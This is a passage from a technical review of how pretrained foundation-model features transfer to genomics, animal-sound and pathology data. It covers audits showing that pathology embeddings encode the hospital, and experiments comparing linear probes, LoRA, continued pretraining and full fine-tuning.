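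On time series, foundation models were compared with a formula that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of up to 512 earlier values. The formula has at most 513 weights to fit, and its average error was 0.551. The best openly available foundation model had an error of 0.538.

### When labels are scarce

To see whether pretraining helps more when labels are few, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20% of the labelled data.

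| Field and method | All labels | 20% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Genomics: Nucleotide Transformer | 0.700 | 0.656 |
| Genomics: Caduceus-PH | 0.725 | 0.610 |
| Genomics: DASHA | 0.761 | 0.595 |
| Satellite: DOFA-Large | 78.8 | 74.3 |
| Satellite: CROMA-Large | 78.0 | 73.1 |
| Satellite: DASHA | 77.9 | 71.5 |

They conclude that networks without pretraining remain competitive. The genomics results also support a different reading, because DASHA lost 0.166 and the Nucleotide Transformer only 0.044, which reversed their ranking. Even 20% of the data was a lot, since the smallest satellite task would have kept about 1,300 labelled images. Pretraining should matter more with only a few dozen labels.

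Frozen features also perform worse when labels are scarce. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested the frozen features of 40 genomic networks on 100 tasks. The average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.488 with the full training data, 0.253 with ten labelled examples per class and 0.106 with one. Promoter tasks kept 39% of their score with one example per class, but scores for recognising viruses and DNA methylation (a chemical mark on DNA) fell almost to the level of guessing.

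### Newer networks

Newer genomic networks have narrowed some of these gaps. In tests by Datta and colleagues on the task with all types of splice site, the frozen features of GENERATOR-v2 (1.2 billion weights) recovered 79% of the fine-tuned score, compared with 70% for the Nucleotide Transformer. However, Omni-DNA, another recent network, recovered only 46%. *GENEB* also includes many newer networks, but it compares pretrained networks only with one another, so it does not show whether they now beat a well-tuned small network.

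Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, offer a reason why networks might learn so little from pretraining on DNA. Many genomic networks are trained to predict hidden pieces of a sequence from the pieces around them. The researchers trained identical networks on English text and on plant DNA, then measured how far each network's predictions were from assigning equal probability to all 4,096 possible pieces, on a scale where complete certainty scores 12 bits. The text networks scored more than 10 bits, while the DNA networks scored about 3 or less than 1, depending on how the researchers divided the DNA into pieces.

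If a missing piece of DNA is hard to predict from the DNA around it, a network has little to gain from learning how the pieces relate. The DNA networks also seemed to make less use of the layers that relate pieces to each other. This explanation is reasonable but unproven, because Rochkoulets and colleagues did not test their networks on biological tasks, and the networks, at 90 million weights, were much smaller than the largest genomic ones.

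Results from gene-activity data, rather than DNA sequences, support the same conclusion. *GeneICL* (2026) tested networks on 80 clinical tasks, such as diagnosis and predicting survival. A network with 4.24 million weights, pretrained directly to predict from labelled examples, beat larger foundation models that had learned from gene-activity data without labels, but it only slightly outperformed simple linear models.

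Brain MRI is a counterexample. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) reports on a competition between networks pretrained on brain scans. Of 19 entries, 16 ranked above a network trained from scratch on the same labelled data, and two ranked above a stronger baseline trained on labelled scans from the same setting as the test. On the classification task, the best entry beat these baselines by 21 and 10.5 AUC points respectively. These margins somewhat overstate the benefit because they come from the best of many entries, but the overall ranking is good evidence that specialist pretraining can help.

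### From birds to whales

Frozen features have worked on animal sounds that differ from the training data. Google DeepMind trained the network Perch 2.0 on over 1.5 million labelled recordings to identify more than 14,500 species, mostly birds. The network converts five seconds of sound into a picture of how loud each pitch is over time, then converts that picture into 1,536 features.

*Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks* (Burns, Harrell and colleagues, 2025) tested Perch 2.0 on recordings from underwater microphones. The model's training data included only about a dozen recordings of whales and their relatives, mostly made above water with phones. For each task, the researchers picked between 4 and 32 labelled recordings per class at random, trained a linear head on the frozen features and tested it on the remaining recordings. They repeated this five times and averaged the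 AUCs.

The table gives results with 16 recordings per class. The killer whale populations look and live differently but belong to one species, so telling them apart by sound requires fine distinctions.

| Network | Main training data | Humpback, killer whale or other sound | Five killer whale populations | Baleen whales and noise | Reef sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perch 2.0 | Birds and other land animals | 0.977 | 0.945 | 0.924 | 0.981 |
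| BirdNET 2.3 | Birds and frogs | 0.959 | 0.933 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| AVES-bio | General audio | 0.916 | 0.879 | 0.893 | 0.979 |
| Google's whale network | Whales | 0.914 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.855 |

The bird networks outperformed the whale network on every task, including the baleen whale task, even though the whale network had been trained on much of that task's test data. Perch 2.0 scored 0.917 on the killer whale populations with only eight recordings per class. An earlier study, *Global birdsong embeddings enable superior transfer learning for bioacoustic classification* (2023), had also found that features from bird networks work for marine mammals, bats and frogs, and work better than features from general audio networks.

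The whale network's original head was a misleading guide to the quality of its features. On the killer whale collection, that head scored 0.612, while a new head on the same frozen features reached 0.954 at telling humpbacks from killer whales. Burns and colleagues suspect that the original head had overfitted to particular microphones.

Perch's developers ran these tests and had used the same tasks to help choose the final version of Perch 2.0, which probably raised its scores. This does not explain why BirdNET, which other researchers developed, did almost as well. Network size may also have affected the results, since the whale network has 4 million weights, BirdNET 20 million and Perch 2.0 about 102 million.

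The killer whale result has a further weakness, because a head could have used the background noise of a place or a microphone as a clue to the population. The recordings came from several organisations with different equipment, the populations do not all live in the same waters, and the researchers drew training and test recordings at random from one pool. Testing on recordings from an organisation left out of training would show how much the background noise matters.

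### What pretraining had to distinguish

Features can fail to transfer even when the new data look similar to the training data. DNA from bacteria and animals uses the same four letters, yet in Ledneva and colleagues' tests, a network pretrained on microbes did badly on other organisms. It scored 0.084 lower on average, and 0.222 lower on splice sites, than two networks of the same general design pretrained on a wider range of species. Bacteria rarely splice their genes, so microbial DNA contains few splicing signals for a network to learn.

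Whale calls, by contrast, are made underwater by another class of animals, but telling them apart requires distinctions that a bird network has already had to make. Burns and colleagues point out that many bird species sound alike, so a network must detect small acoustic details to identify thousands of them. They add that birds and marine mammals produce sound in a physically similar way. Neither explanation has been tested, but the first would also explain why bird networks outperform general audio networks.

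Pretraining on a closely related question has helped in genomics too. *SPACE* (2025) presents a network trained to predict laboratory measurements of genome activity instead of missing letters, and concludes that this works better than learning from sequences alone. In *GENEB*, SPACE and a similar network called Enformer ranked in the top two for enhancers and other regulatory DNA, which control when genes are active. Ledneva and her co-authors caution that these networks also have an unusual design, so the training data may not fully explain their results.

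DINOv3 was trained without labels and still performed well on polyps and chest X-rays, so labels are not essential for this kind of transfer. The features it learned from photographs were apparently useful for lumps and large structures but not for the fine texture of tissue.

Results also depend on how the software summarises an input. Averaging works when evidence is spread throughout a recording, a scan or a promoter, but less well when the answer depends on one position, as with splice sites.

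The successes were also measured against weaker baselines than many of the failures. Perch 2.0 was compared only with other pretrained networks, as was DINOv3 on chest X-rays. In electron microscopy, DINOv3 was compared with networks designed for neurons, and the genomic foundation models were compared with DASHA. No one can train a strong whale classifier from scratch on 16 recordings per class, so the comparison among pretrained networks was the relevant one for Perch's users. A laboratory with 20,000 labelled sequences can train a small network of its own, which is worth trying before relying on a large frozen one.

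A user with few labels still cannot simply choose a benchmark's winner. In 8 of the 13 categories in *GENEB*, the network that did best with full training data was not the best with ten examples per class. For telling coding from non-coding DNA, for instance, a network with 3 billion weights led on the full data, 0.904 to 0.894, but with ten examples per class it lost to one with 86 million, 0.694 to 0.748.

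## Audits of what pathology embeddings encode across hospitals

UNI detected cancer on lymph-node slides far better than networks pretrained on photographs, so its features clearly encode tumours. They also encode which hospital made each slide, and in many pathology networks the hospital affects the similarity between slide embeddings more than the disease does.

A pathology laboratory preserves tissue, cuts it into thin sections, stains them and scans them. The usual stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), turns cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink, but the exact shades depend on each laboratory's chemicals and timing. Section thickness also varies, and scanners differ in optics, resolution and image-processing software. In Camelyon, a public collection of lymph-node slides, images from Utrecht are much more purple than those from Radboud, another Dutch hospital.

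Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, explain why pretraining records these marks. Pathology networks mostly learn without labels, by picking up patterns that recur across images, and a laboratory's stain recurs as reliably as any kind of cell. One common method trains a network to give similar features to two crops of the same image. Both crops come from the same laboratory and scanner, so features that encode the stain help the network match them.

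### Counting neighbours

To measure which signal dominates, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index. They took 2,000 small squares, called patches, from slides of five types of cancer at five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated

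R = Σ_i Σ_j 1(y_j = y_i) / Σ_i Σ_j 1(c_j = c_i)

Here i runs over the patches and j over the neighbours of patch i, y is the cancer type, c is the medical centre, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The top line counts neighbours with the same cancer type, and the bottom line counts neighbours from the same medical centre.

For example, suppose a breast-cancer patch from hospital A has five neighbours. Two are breast-cancer patches from A, one is a colon patch from A, one is a liver patch from A, and one is a breast-cancer patch from hospital B. Three neighbours share the patch's cancer type and four share its hospital, so R is 3/4, or 0.75. A value below 1 means more neighbours share the hospital than the cancer type.

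Of the ten public pathology networks in this audit, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A linear classifier trained on each network's features correctly identified the hospital for 93% to 99% of patches, but the cancer type for only 69% to 83%.

Virchow2's embeddings predicted the hospital about as accurately as UNI's (95.7% against 95.6%). Its higher index therefore means that cancer type had more influence on the distances between patches, not that the embeddings lacked information about the hospital.

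### PathoROB and its new scale

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the audit to 20 networks. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes, such as tissue and cancer types, from 34 medical centres. No network was fully robust. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the team work, reports that the hospital could be predicted from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. Larger networks trained on more varied data did best, as did networks trained on both images and text.

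PathoROB uses a different formula for the index, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. It ignores neighbours that match a patch in both respects or in neither, and calculates

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO counts neighbours with the same biological class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same hospital. In the example above, SO is 1 and OS is 2, so the new index is 0.33. It runs from 0 to 1, and for any given set of neighbours, a score of 0.5 corresponds to 1 on the old scale.

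The old formula could make a network look better than it was. Suppose 40 of a patch's 50 neighbours match both its tissue and its hospital, and the other ten match only its hospital. The old index is 40/50, or 0.8, which seems close to balance. The new index is 0, because no neighbour is the same tissue from another hospital, which would be evidence that the network can recognise tissue across hospitals.

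In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report that the 20 networks averaged between 0.463 and 0.877 on the new scale. Scores differed widely between datasets. The table compares the original index with PathoROB scores from *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), measured before the networks were altered.

| Network | Original index | PathoROB, several cancers | PathoROB, lymph nodes | PathoROB, oesophagus |
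|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.623 | 0.011 | 0.795 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 |

On lymph nodes, fewer than 2% of Phikon-v2's informative neighbours showed the same tissue from the other hospital, compared with more than three-quarters on oesophageal tissue. A network's average score may therefore not apply to a particular user's slides.

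The lymph-node scores also depend on a minority of the patches. Grisi and colleagues found that fewer than half of the patches had any informative neighbours among the 11 that PathoROB examines there, and for UNI fewer than 10% did. They therefore search further out, until they have found five neighbours of each informative kind, and calculate a margin for every patch:

(a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the average distance from a patch to the five nearest patches of other tissue from the same hospital, and b is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same tissue from another hospital. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the margin is −0.2, and hospital affects distances around that patch more than tissue type does.

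This measure ranked the networks in nearly the same order as the index, but it also showed how many patches were affected. The margin was zero or negative for 13% of lymph-node patches with Virchow2 and for 99% with Hibou-L, another pathology network.

Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed this. A classifier that gives each patch the majority label of its nearest neighbours distinguished tumour from normal tissue about 97% of the time with Hibou-L, and just as often with CONCH, one of the most robust networks. It does well with either because each patch has neighbours of the same tissue from its own hospital. The difference between the networks would matter for slides from a hospital with no labelled examples.

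Grisi and his co-authors also tested DINOv2-B, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. It was the worst of the networks at recognising tumours, but its index on lymph nodes was 0.561, higher than that of 12 of the 20 pathology networks, including UNI (0.108). Pretraining on slides apparently makes the features encode both disease and laboratory more strongly, and sometimes the increase is larger for laboratory.

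### How the hospital misleads an analyst

A map of pathology features may group patches by hospital rather than by disease. Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's features for lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals that use the same scanner model formed one cloud, and patches from each of the other two formed a separate cloud. When the researchers grouped the patches automatically, the groups matched the hospitals with a score of 0.46 and tumour status with a score of 0.00, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Someone rearranging this map by dragging slides would have to overcome the scanner differences before they could sort by disease.

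Differences between hospitals can also distort searches for similar cases. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, measured the distance from a tumour patch's embedding to those of other patches. Tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far away as normal patches from the same hospital. A search for similar tumours could therefore rank normal tissue from the same hospital above matching tumours from elsewhere.

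Classifiers are most at risk when hospital and diagnosis are linked in the training data, for example when a cancer centre supplies most of the tumours and a general hospital most of the healthy tissue. The 2024 study tested this with linear probes on lymph-node patches. When each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, accuracy was above 90%. When all the tumour patches in the training data came from one hospital and all the normal patches from the other, and the test data reversed this arrangement, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and below 20% for some networks.

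That reversal is a deliberately harsh test, because a probe that had learned only to recognise the hospital would get every patch wrong. Real collections are rarely so extreme, but accuracy dropped considerably even when five-sixths of each hospital's training patches belonged to one class.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether the problem persists when a trained head combines all the patches of a slide into one prediction. They varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides across five levels, from none to complete, but kept the two unlinked in the test slides. Performance generally fell as the link grew stronger. Averaged over the five levels and four datasets, with one type of head, balanced accuracy was 85% for CONCH, 72% for Virchow2 and 67% for KAIKO, the least robust network.

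CONCH and KEEP, the two networks trained on images with text, had the most robust features in this comparison, which agrees with PathoROB. But training with text does not guarantee good results. With the same type of head, KEEP had the lowest score of all six networks on lymph nodes, at 55%.

### Correcting colours and features

Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of every image to match a reference. In the 2024 study by Kömen and colleagues, it made the hospital harder to identify, but for most networks a linear probe still identified the correct one more than 97% of the time on lymph-node slides from two hospitals, and more than 80% of the time on lung-cancer slides from five sources. It also improved tumour classifiers trained on data in which hospital and diagnosis were linked, but they still did no better than chance when the link was complete. Matching colours does not correct for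 differences in section thickness or scanner sharpness, so some trace of the laboratory is likely to remain.

Batch correction adjusts the features rather than the images. A widely used method, ComBat, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches every feature, then reverses the change. This is risky when hospitals treat different patients. Suppose a feature is 1 for tumours and 0 for normal tissue at both hospitals, but 90% of hospital A's patches are tumours and only 10% of B's are. The feature averages 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B. Subtracting each hospital's average gives tumours from A a value of 0.1 and normal tissue from B a value of −0.1, so they become nearly identical, while tumours from B have a value of 0.9. The correction has removed part of the difference between tumours and normal tissue along with the difference between hospitals. ComBat can avoid this by taking known diagnoses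 into account, but a new slide has not been diagnosed yet.

Carretero and colleagues found that ComBat batch correction lowered performance in 34 of 48 combinations of network, head and dataset, with an average drop of 0.63 percentage points over all 48. It improved performance in nine of 12 combinations on lymph nodes but lowered it in 11 of 12 on breast cancer. Kömen and colleagues were more positive about corrections of this general kind. They found in PathoROB that choosing a more robust network and correcting its output considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them. A laboratory considering batch correction should therefore test it on its own task first.

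### Fine-tuning against the hospital signature

The most effective remedy so far is to fine-tune the networks themselves. In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology networks and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.47 to 0.81. When the researchers repeated their automatic grouping of lymph-node patches by Phikon-v2 embeddings, the groups' agreement with the hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and their agreement with tumour status rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The fine-tuning used no slides from those five hospitals.

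The networks did not become less useful in the process, as their average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. However, not every network recovered. The original Phikon improved only from 0.011 to 0.244 on lymph nodes.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that Filiot's team did not disclose its training data or method, so others cannot repeat the work. It presents an open alternative called SPECTRA, which uses images of the same 46 kinds of human tissue, prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven scanners. At each step, SPECTRA takes a patch made with one combination of stain and scanner and trains the network to find the same spot among 900 patches made with another. All 900 share a stain and scanner, so the network can identify the right one only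 by its tissue.

SPECTRA raised the index of all seven networks tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. But the networks also improved on a separate set of 38 slide-classification tasks, where the average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038.

On a dataset drawn from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, however, classification scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five points on average. Hospital and cancer type are closely linked in that archive, so the original networks may have scored well partly by recognising hospitals. If so, the lower scores are a more accurate measure of performance. SPECTRA may instead have removed some useful biological information. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and slides from hospitals outside the archive would be a better test.

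### Conflicting benchmarks and the step to patients

Simulated changes to images have produced a different ranking. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, added noise, blur, colour shifts and other distortions to patches and measured how well linear probes still classified them. Phikon-v2 was among the most robust of 12 pathology networks, despite its very low index on lymph nodes. Both findings can be true because a probe can tolerate an artificial colour shift even when the features cluster by hospital. But a laboratory choosing a network for use at several hospitals should give more weight to tests on real slides from different hospitals, because those slides differ in many ways at once.

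*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* gives reason to doubt that a signature is in itself a warning sign. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven networks on nine prostate slides, all from one hospital, and measured how well the features identified the slide a patch came from. HistoEncoder, a network pretrained on prostate tissue, was the best both at identifying the slide (90%) and at grading tissue on slides it had no labels for (60%). Virchow2 was worse at both (81% and 47%). Nine slides are too few to rank networks reliably, but the result is consistent with the idea that a network can encode a signature without depending on it.

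*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, reports more encouraging results. Several networks performed well under controlled changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Including such slides is an easy precaution for anyone training a head on frozen features, because it gives the head examples of the same diagnosis under different stains.

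The robustness index helps predict how much accuracy a classifier loses when hospital and diagnosis are linked in training. Across 20 networks, Grisi and colleagues found that those with higher indices lost less. But the index is a poor guide to overall usefulness. Before fine-tuning, GenBio-PathFM had the highest index of Filiot's ten networks (0.886) and Phikon-v2 the lowest (0.469), yet they scored 54.0 and 54.1 on the 63 slide-level tasks.

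Neither the index nor these task scores measure what happens to patients. A hospital signature harms someone only if a classifier relies on it, the resulting error gets past the pathologist, and the wrong diagnosis changes the treatment. An audit of features examines none of these steps. It also detects only the influences that researchers have labelled, such as the hospital, so it can miss harm from an unrecorded change of reagent or a difference between groups of patients. Researchers would have to follow a more robust network's use in hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and compare patients' diagnoses and outcomes with those under existing practice, to learn whether it leads to fewer missed cancers or better treatment.

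## Experiments on adapting a pretrained network to new data

The fine-tuned pathology networks show that users can change published features. The several methods for doing this differ in how much of the network they alter and how many labels and how much computing they need. Experiments on these methods vary one or both of the gaps described earlier: the pretraining gap, between the pretraining data and the analysis data, and the adaptation gap, between the labelled data used for adaptation and the data encountered later.

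### What each method can change

| Method | What it changes | Labels | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head | How much each feature counts | Few | Very little |
| Small added modules | The features, within a narrow limit | Few to moderate | Moderate |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Moderate | High |
| Continued pretraining | The features, with no particular question in mind | None, except for the head | Moderate to high |
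| Training from scratch | Everything, from random starting weights | Many | Many passes over the data, though the network can be small |

The best-known small modules are low-rank adapters (LoRA). Each layer of a network multiplies its input by tables of weights. In DINOv2-Small, an image network with 22 million weights, many of these tables have 384 rows and 384 columns, which makes 147,456 weights. LoRA leaves such a table W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin tables, A and B:

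h = Wx + γBAx

Here x is the layer's input, h is its output and γ is a fixed scaling factor. A has r rows and 384 columns, and B has 384 rows and r columns. The user chooses the rank r. With a rank of 4, A and B have 3,072 weights between them, about 2% of the number in W. A reduces the input to four weighted sums, so the correction depends only on those sums. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original network's behaviour. After training, the user can add the correction to W, and the adapted network then runs as fast as the original.

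Because these corrections lie inside the network, LoRA, like full fine-tuning, can separate two images whose final features were identical. LoRA also needs less memory than full fine-tuning. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that AdamW, a common training method, needs 16 bytes for every weight it trains, while a frozen weight needs only the 4 bytes that store it. Fully fine-tuning a network with a billion weights therefore takes 16 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. Training only adapters that add 3% to the weights reduces this to about 4.5 gigabytes. The SPECTRA adapters in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* added 2.7% to 4.4%, and training took between one and eight hours per pathology network on two high-end processors.

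Continued pretraining trains the pretrained network further on the user's own unlabelled data, using the same kind of label-free task as before, such as matching two crops of one image. Training from scratch starts without the pretrained features, so the network neither benefits from them nor is limited by what they lack.

### Adapted networks against networks trained from scratch

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared most of these options on outlining polyps in colonoscopy images, lumps in breast ultrasound images and marks on skin. They adapted DINOv2-Small, which was pretrained on 142 million unlabelled ordinary images. They compared it with two versions of U-Net, the standard design for outlining things in medical images, each with about 8 million weights and no pretraining.

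The pretraining gap was large in every test. The researchers varied the adaptation gap by testing each network on held-out images from the source of its training data and on images from other institutions. The table gives Dice scores for LoRA with a rank of 32 and for whichever U-Net did better on each set.

| Test images | Source | Better U-Net | DINOv2 with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps, Kvasir | Same as training | 88.0% | 88.8% |
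| Polyps, CVC-ClinicDB | Same as training | 88.3% | 86.8% |
| Breast, BUSI | Same as training | 82.4% | 80.3% |
| Polyps, CVC-ColonDB | Elsewhere | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Polyps, ETIS | Elsewhere | 63.2% | 69.8% |
| Breast, BrEaST | Elsewhere | 65.5% | 71.3% |
| Breast, BUS-UCLM | Elsewhere | 63.2% | 70.5% |
| Skin, PH2 | Elsewhere | 91.7% | 92.5% |

Repeating one run with the same settings changed its score by up to 1.3 points, so the differences on Kvasir and PH2 are too small to interpret. On images from the same sources as the training data, the U-Nets matched or slightly outperformed the adapted DINOv2. On polyp and breast images from other sources, DINOv2 led by three to seven points. Pretraining on ordinary images therefore helped mainly when the test images came from a different source than the images used for adaptation, although DINOv2 also differs from a U-Net in size and design. Training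 the DINOv2 design from random weights would have isolated the effect of pretraining.

The adapted network usually drew edges less precisely than the U-Nets. It marked no polyp in 10 of the 380 CVC-ColonDB images, while the U-Nets did this at most once. However, it needed only 40 training passes over the polyp and breast data, compared with 300 for the U-Nets.

Kutlusan and Li also varied how much of DINOv2 they trained. For polyps and breast images, most of the improvement over frozen features came from training only the biases, the constants that layers add to their sums. Together, the biases and the head made up 51,841 weights, or 0.24% of the total. The frozen features were paired with a head of only 385 weights, so a better head might have closed part of the gap. On polyps, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning while training 2.7% as many weights.

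That last result depends on carefully chosen settings. In an earlier run, Kutlusan and Li used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for the whole network and stopped after 15 passes, which made full fine-tuning look clearly worse than it did later.

Comparisons on text have the same problem. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports average accuracies over 17 tasks and 18 models of 74.5% for LoRA, 71.8% for full fine-tuning and 62.0% for the unadapted models. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which tests classifiers that flag unsafe prompts, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. But the learning rate chosen in advance lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points compared with a better one, and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, which is enough to account for the whole difference. Neither of these results involves an adaptation gap.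 For satellite images, *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) concludes that LoRA matches or exceeds full fine-tuning, but that working in new regions remains difficult.

### When a new head is not enough

Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, varied both gaps. Their task was to distinguish dividing cells, which pathologists count to judge how aggressive a tumour is, from similar-looking cells. They trained on one of five human and canine tumour types and tested on the other four.

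On the unfamiliar tumours, linear probes on pathology networks had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66. A probe on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. With LoRA, the three best pathology networks reached 0.85 to 0.88, almost as high as on the tumour type they had trained on. However, the LoRA runs, unlike the probes, also used randomly altered copies of the training images, which can by themselves make a classifier less sensitive to a change of scanner.

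When training and test images came from the same collection, a ResNet-50 fully fine-tuned from its ImageNet weights beat linear probes on all the pathology networks. The size of the margin is uncertain because the article prints identical probe scores for two different collections, probably by mistake. Even with LoRA, a small DINOv3 did worse than a fully fine-tuned network of the same size. Ammeling and colleagues take this as a sign that LoRA is not enough when the pretraining data differ greatly from the new data, but DINOv3's scores varied widely from run to run.

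*Stranger Things* (2026) examines a different mismatch between training data and new data, in which familiar objects appear without their usual neighbours. The proposed method is to paste objects into unusual scenes and train on the resulting images. When DINOv3 was frozen and only a linear head was trained, versions of this method reduced a measure of context bias from 23.9 to between 6.0 and 9.2. With the most effective version, fine-tuning the whole network brought the measure to −0.8, compared with 6.0 when only the head was trained. The bias that remained after training only the head probably lay in the frozen features, where a linear head could not separate an object from its usual surroundings.

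### More pretraining, without labels

Continued pretraining is meant to narrow the gap between the data a network was pretrained on and the new data. *DIET-CP* (2025) describes a way to do this with a small number of unlabelled medical images. When each image was given the class of the labelled images with the most similar features, the method raised F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 17.8 points for DINOv2 and 12.4 for DINOv3. With a linear probe, the gains were 4.8 and 4.4 points.

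The difference suggests that the original features already contained much of the relevant information, but that other signals had more effect on the distances between images. If so, continued pretraining would help analysts who rely on maps and similarity searches more than those who train a probe.

Many users cannot easily resume the original training. *DIET-CP* points out that developers often publish a network's weights without the other files that training requires, and that the usual methods have many settings and suit far larger datasets. Ebouky (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Segmentation with Continual Self-Supervised Pre-training*, makes training less demanding by training only small added modules.

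More pretraining on a collection can also make the features reflect its unwanted patterns more strongly, such as how a hospital stains its slides. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) address this using the metadata that already accompanies many images. Their method, FINO, trains the network to keep some of the recorded factors in its features and suppress others. In microscopy, satellite imaging, wildlife monitoring and medical imaging, it did better than ordinary continued pretraining and fully supervised adaptation.

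### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Kumar and colleagues warn in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can make a network worse. Their argument concerns the adaptation gap and assumes that the pretrained features are good.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the severity of a disease appears as x₁ under hospital A's stain and as x₂ under hospital B's, and the correct score is 4x₁ + 4x₂. Pretraining has supplied one feature,

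z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

with b₁ = b₂ = 1. This feature is ideal because it treats the two stains alike. The prediction is v × z, where v is the head, and v starts at an arbitrary value, say 1. The only labelled slide comes from hospital A. It has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and its correct score is 4.

A linear probe changes only v, which rises to 4. The prediction becomes 4x₁ + 4x₂, which is correct at both hospitals.

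Fine-tuning trains v, b₁ and b₂ together. At each step, v rises in proportion to the error times b₁, and b₁ rises in proportion to the error times v. Both start at 1, so they stay equal as they rise, until each is 2 and their product is 4. The change in b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 on this slide, so b₂ stays at 1. The final prediction is 2 × (2x₁ + x₂), or 4x₁ + 2x₂.

| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Score for a slide from A (correct: 4) | Score for a slide from B (correct: 4) |
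|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Fine-tuning fitted hospital A perfectly but halved the scores at hospital B. The new head suits the altered feature for A, but it also applies to slides from B, whose feature has not changed. Training the head first avoids this drop, because the error is zero once v is 4 and fine-tuning then has nothing to correct.

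The same reasoning works with many features. If B is now the table of weights that turns inputs into features and v is a list of head weights, one training step on an example x with label y changes B by

ΔB = 2η(y − ŷ) v xᵀ

where ŷ is the current prediction and η is the learning rate. Take a new input u that is perpendicular to every training input, so that xᵀu = 0. Its features, Bu, change by 2η(y − ŷ) v xᵀu, which is also 0. The weights change only along directions present in the fine-tuning data, while the head changes for all inputs.

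From this, Kumar and colleagues derive a lower limit on the average squared error on new data, L:

√L ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here k is the number of features, w is the correct rule written as weights on the raw inputs, and σ measures how much the new data vary in their least varied direction. Cos θ measures how much the pretrained features depend on directions missing from the fine-tuning data. The starting head's error is φ, and the error in the pretrained features is at most ε. When the features are perfect, ε is 0 and the limit is above zero for any badly started head. The limit holds throughout training, so stopping early cannot remove it. It disappears when φ is 0, which is the reason for training the head first.

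The proof covers only two-layer linear networks whose training data span fewer directions than the input space. Real slides from two hospitals share most of their directions, so fine-tuning on one hospital's slides will also change the features of the other's.

### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on ten changes of data, all of them adaptation gaps. For example, one network learned to recognise objects from sketches and was then tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Another learned to classify satellite images of North America and was then tested on images of Africa and Europe. A third learned to recognise bears from black bears and sloth bears and was then tested on brown bears and polar bears. Four of the ten tests used variations on ImageNet.

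| Method | Average accuracy, data like the labelled examples | Average accuracy, changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

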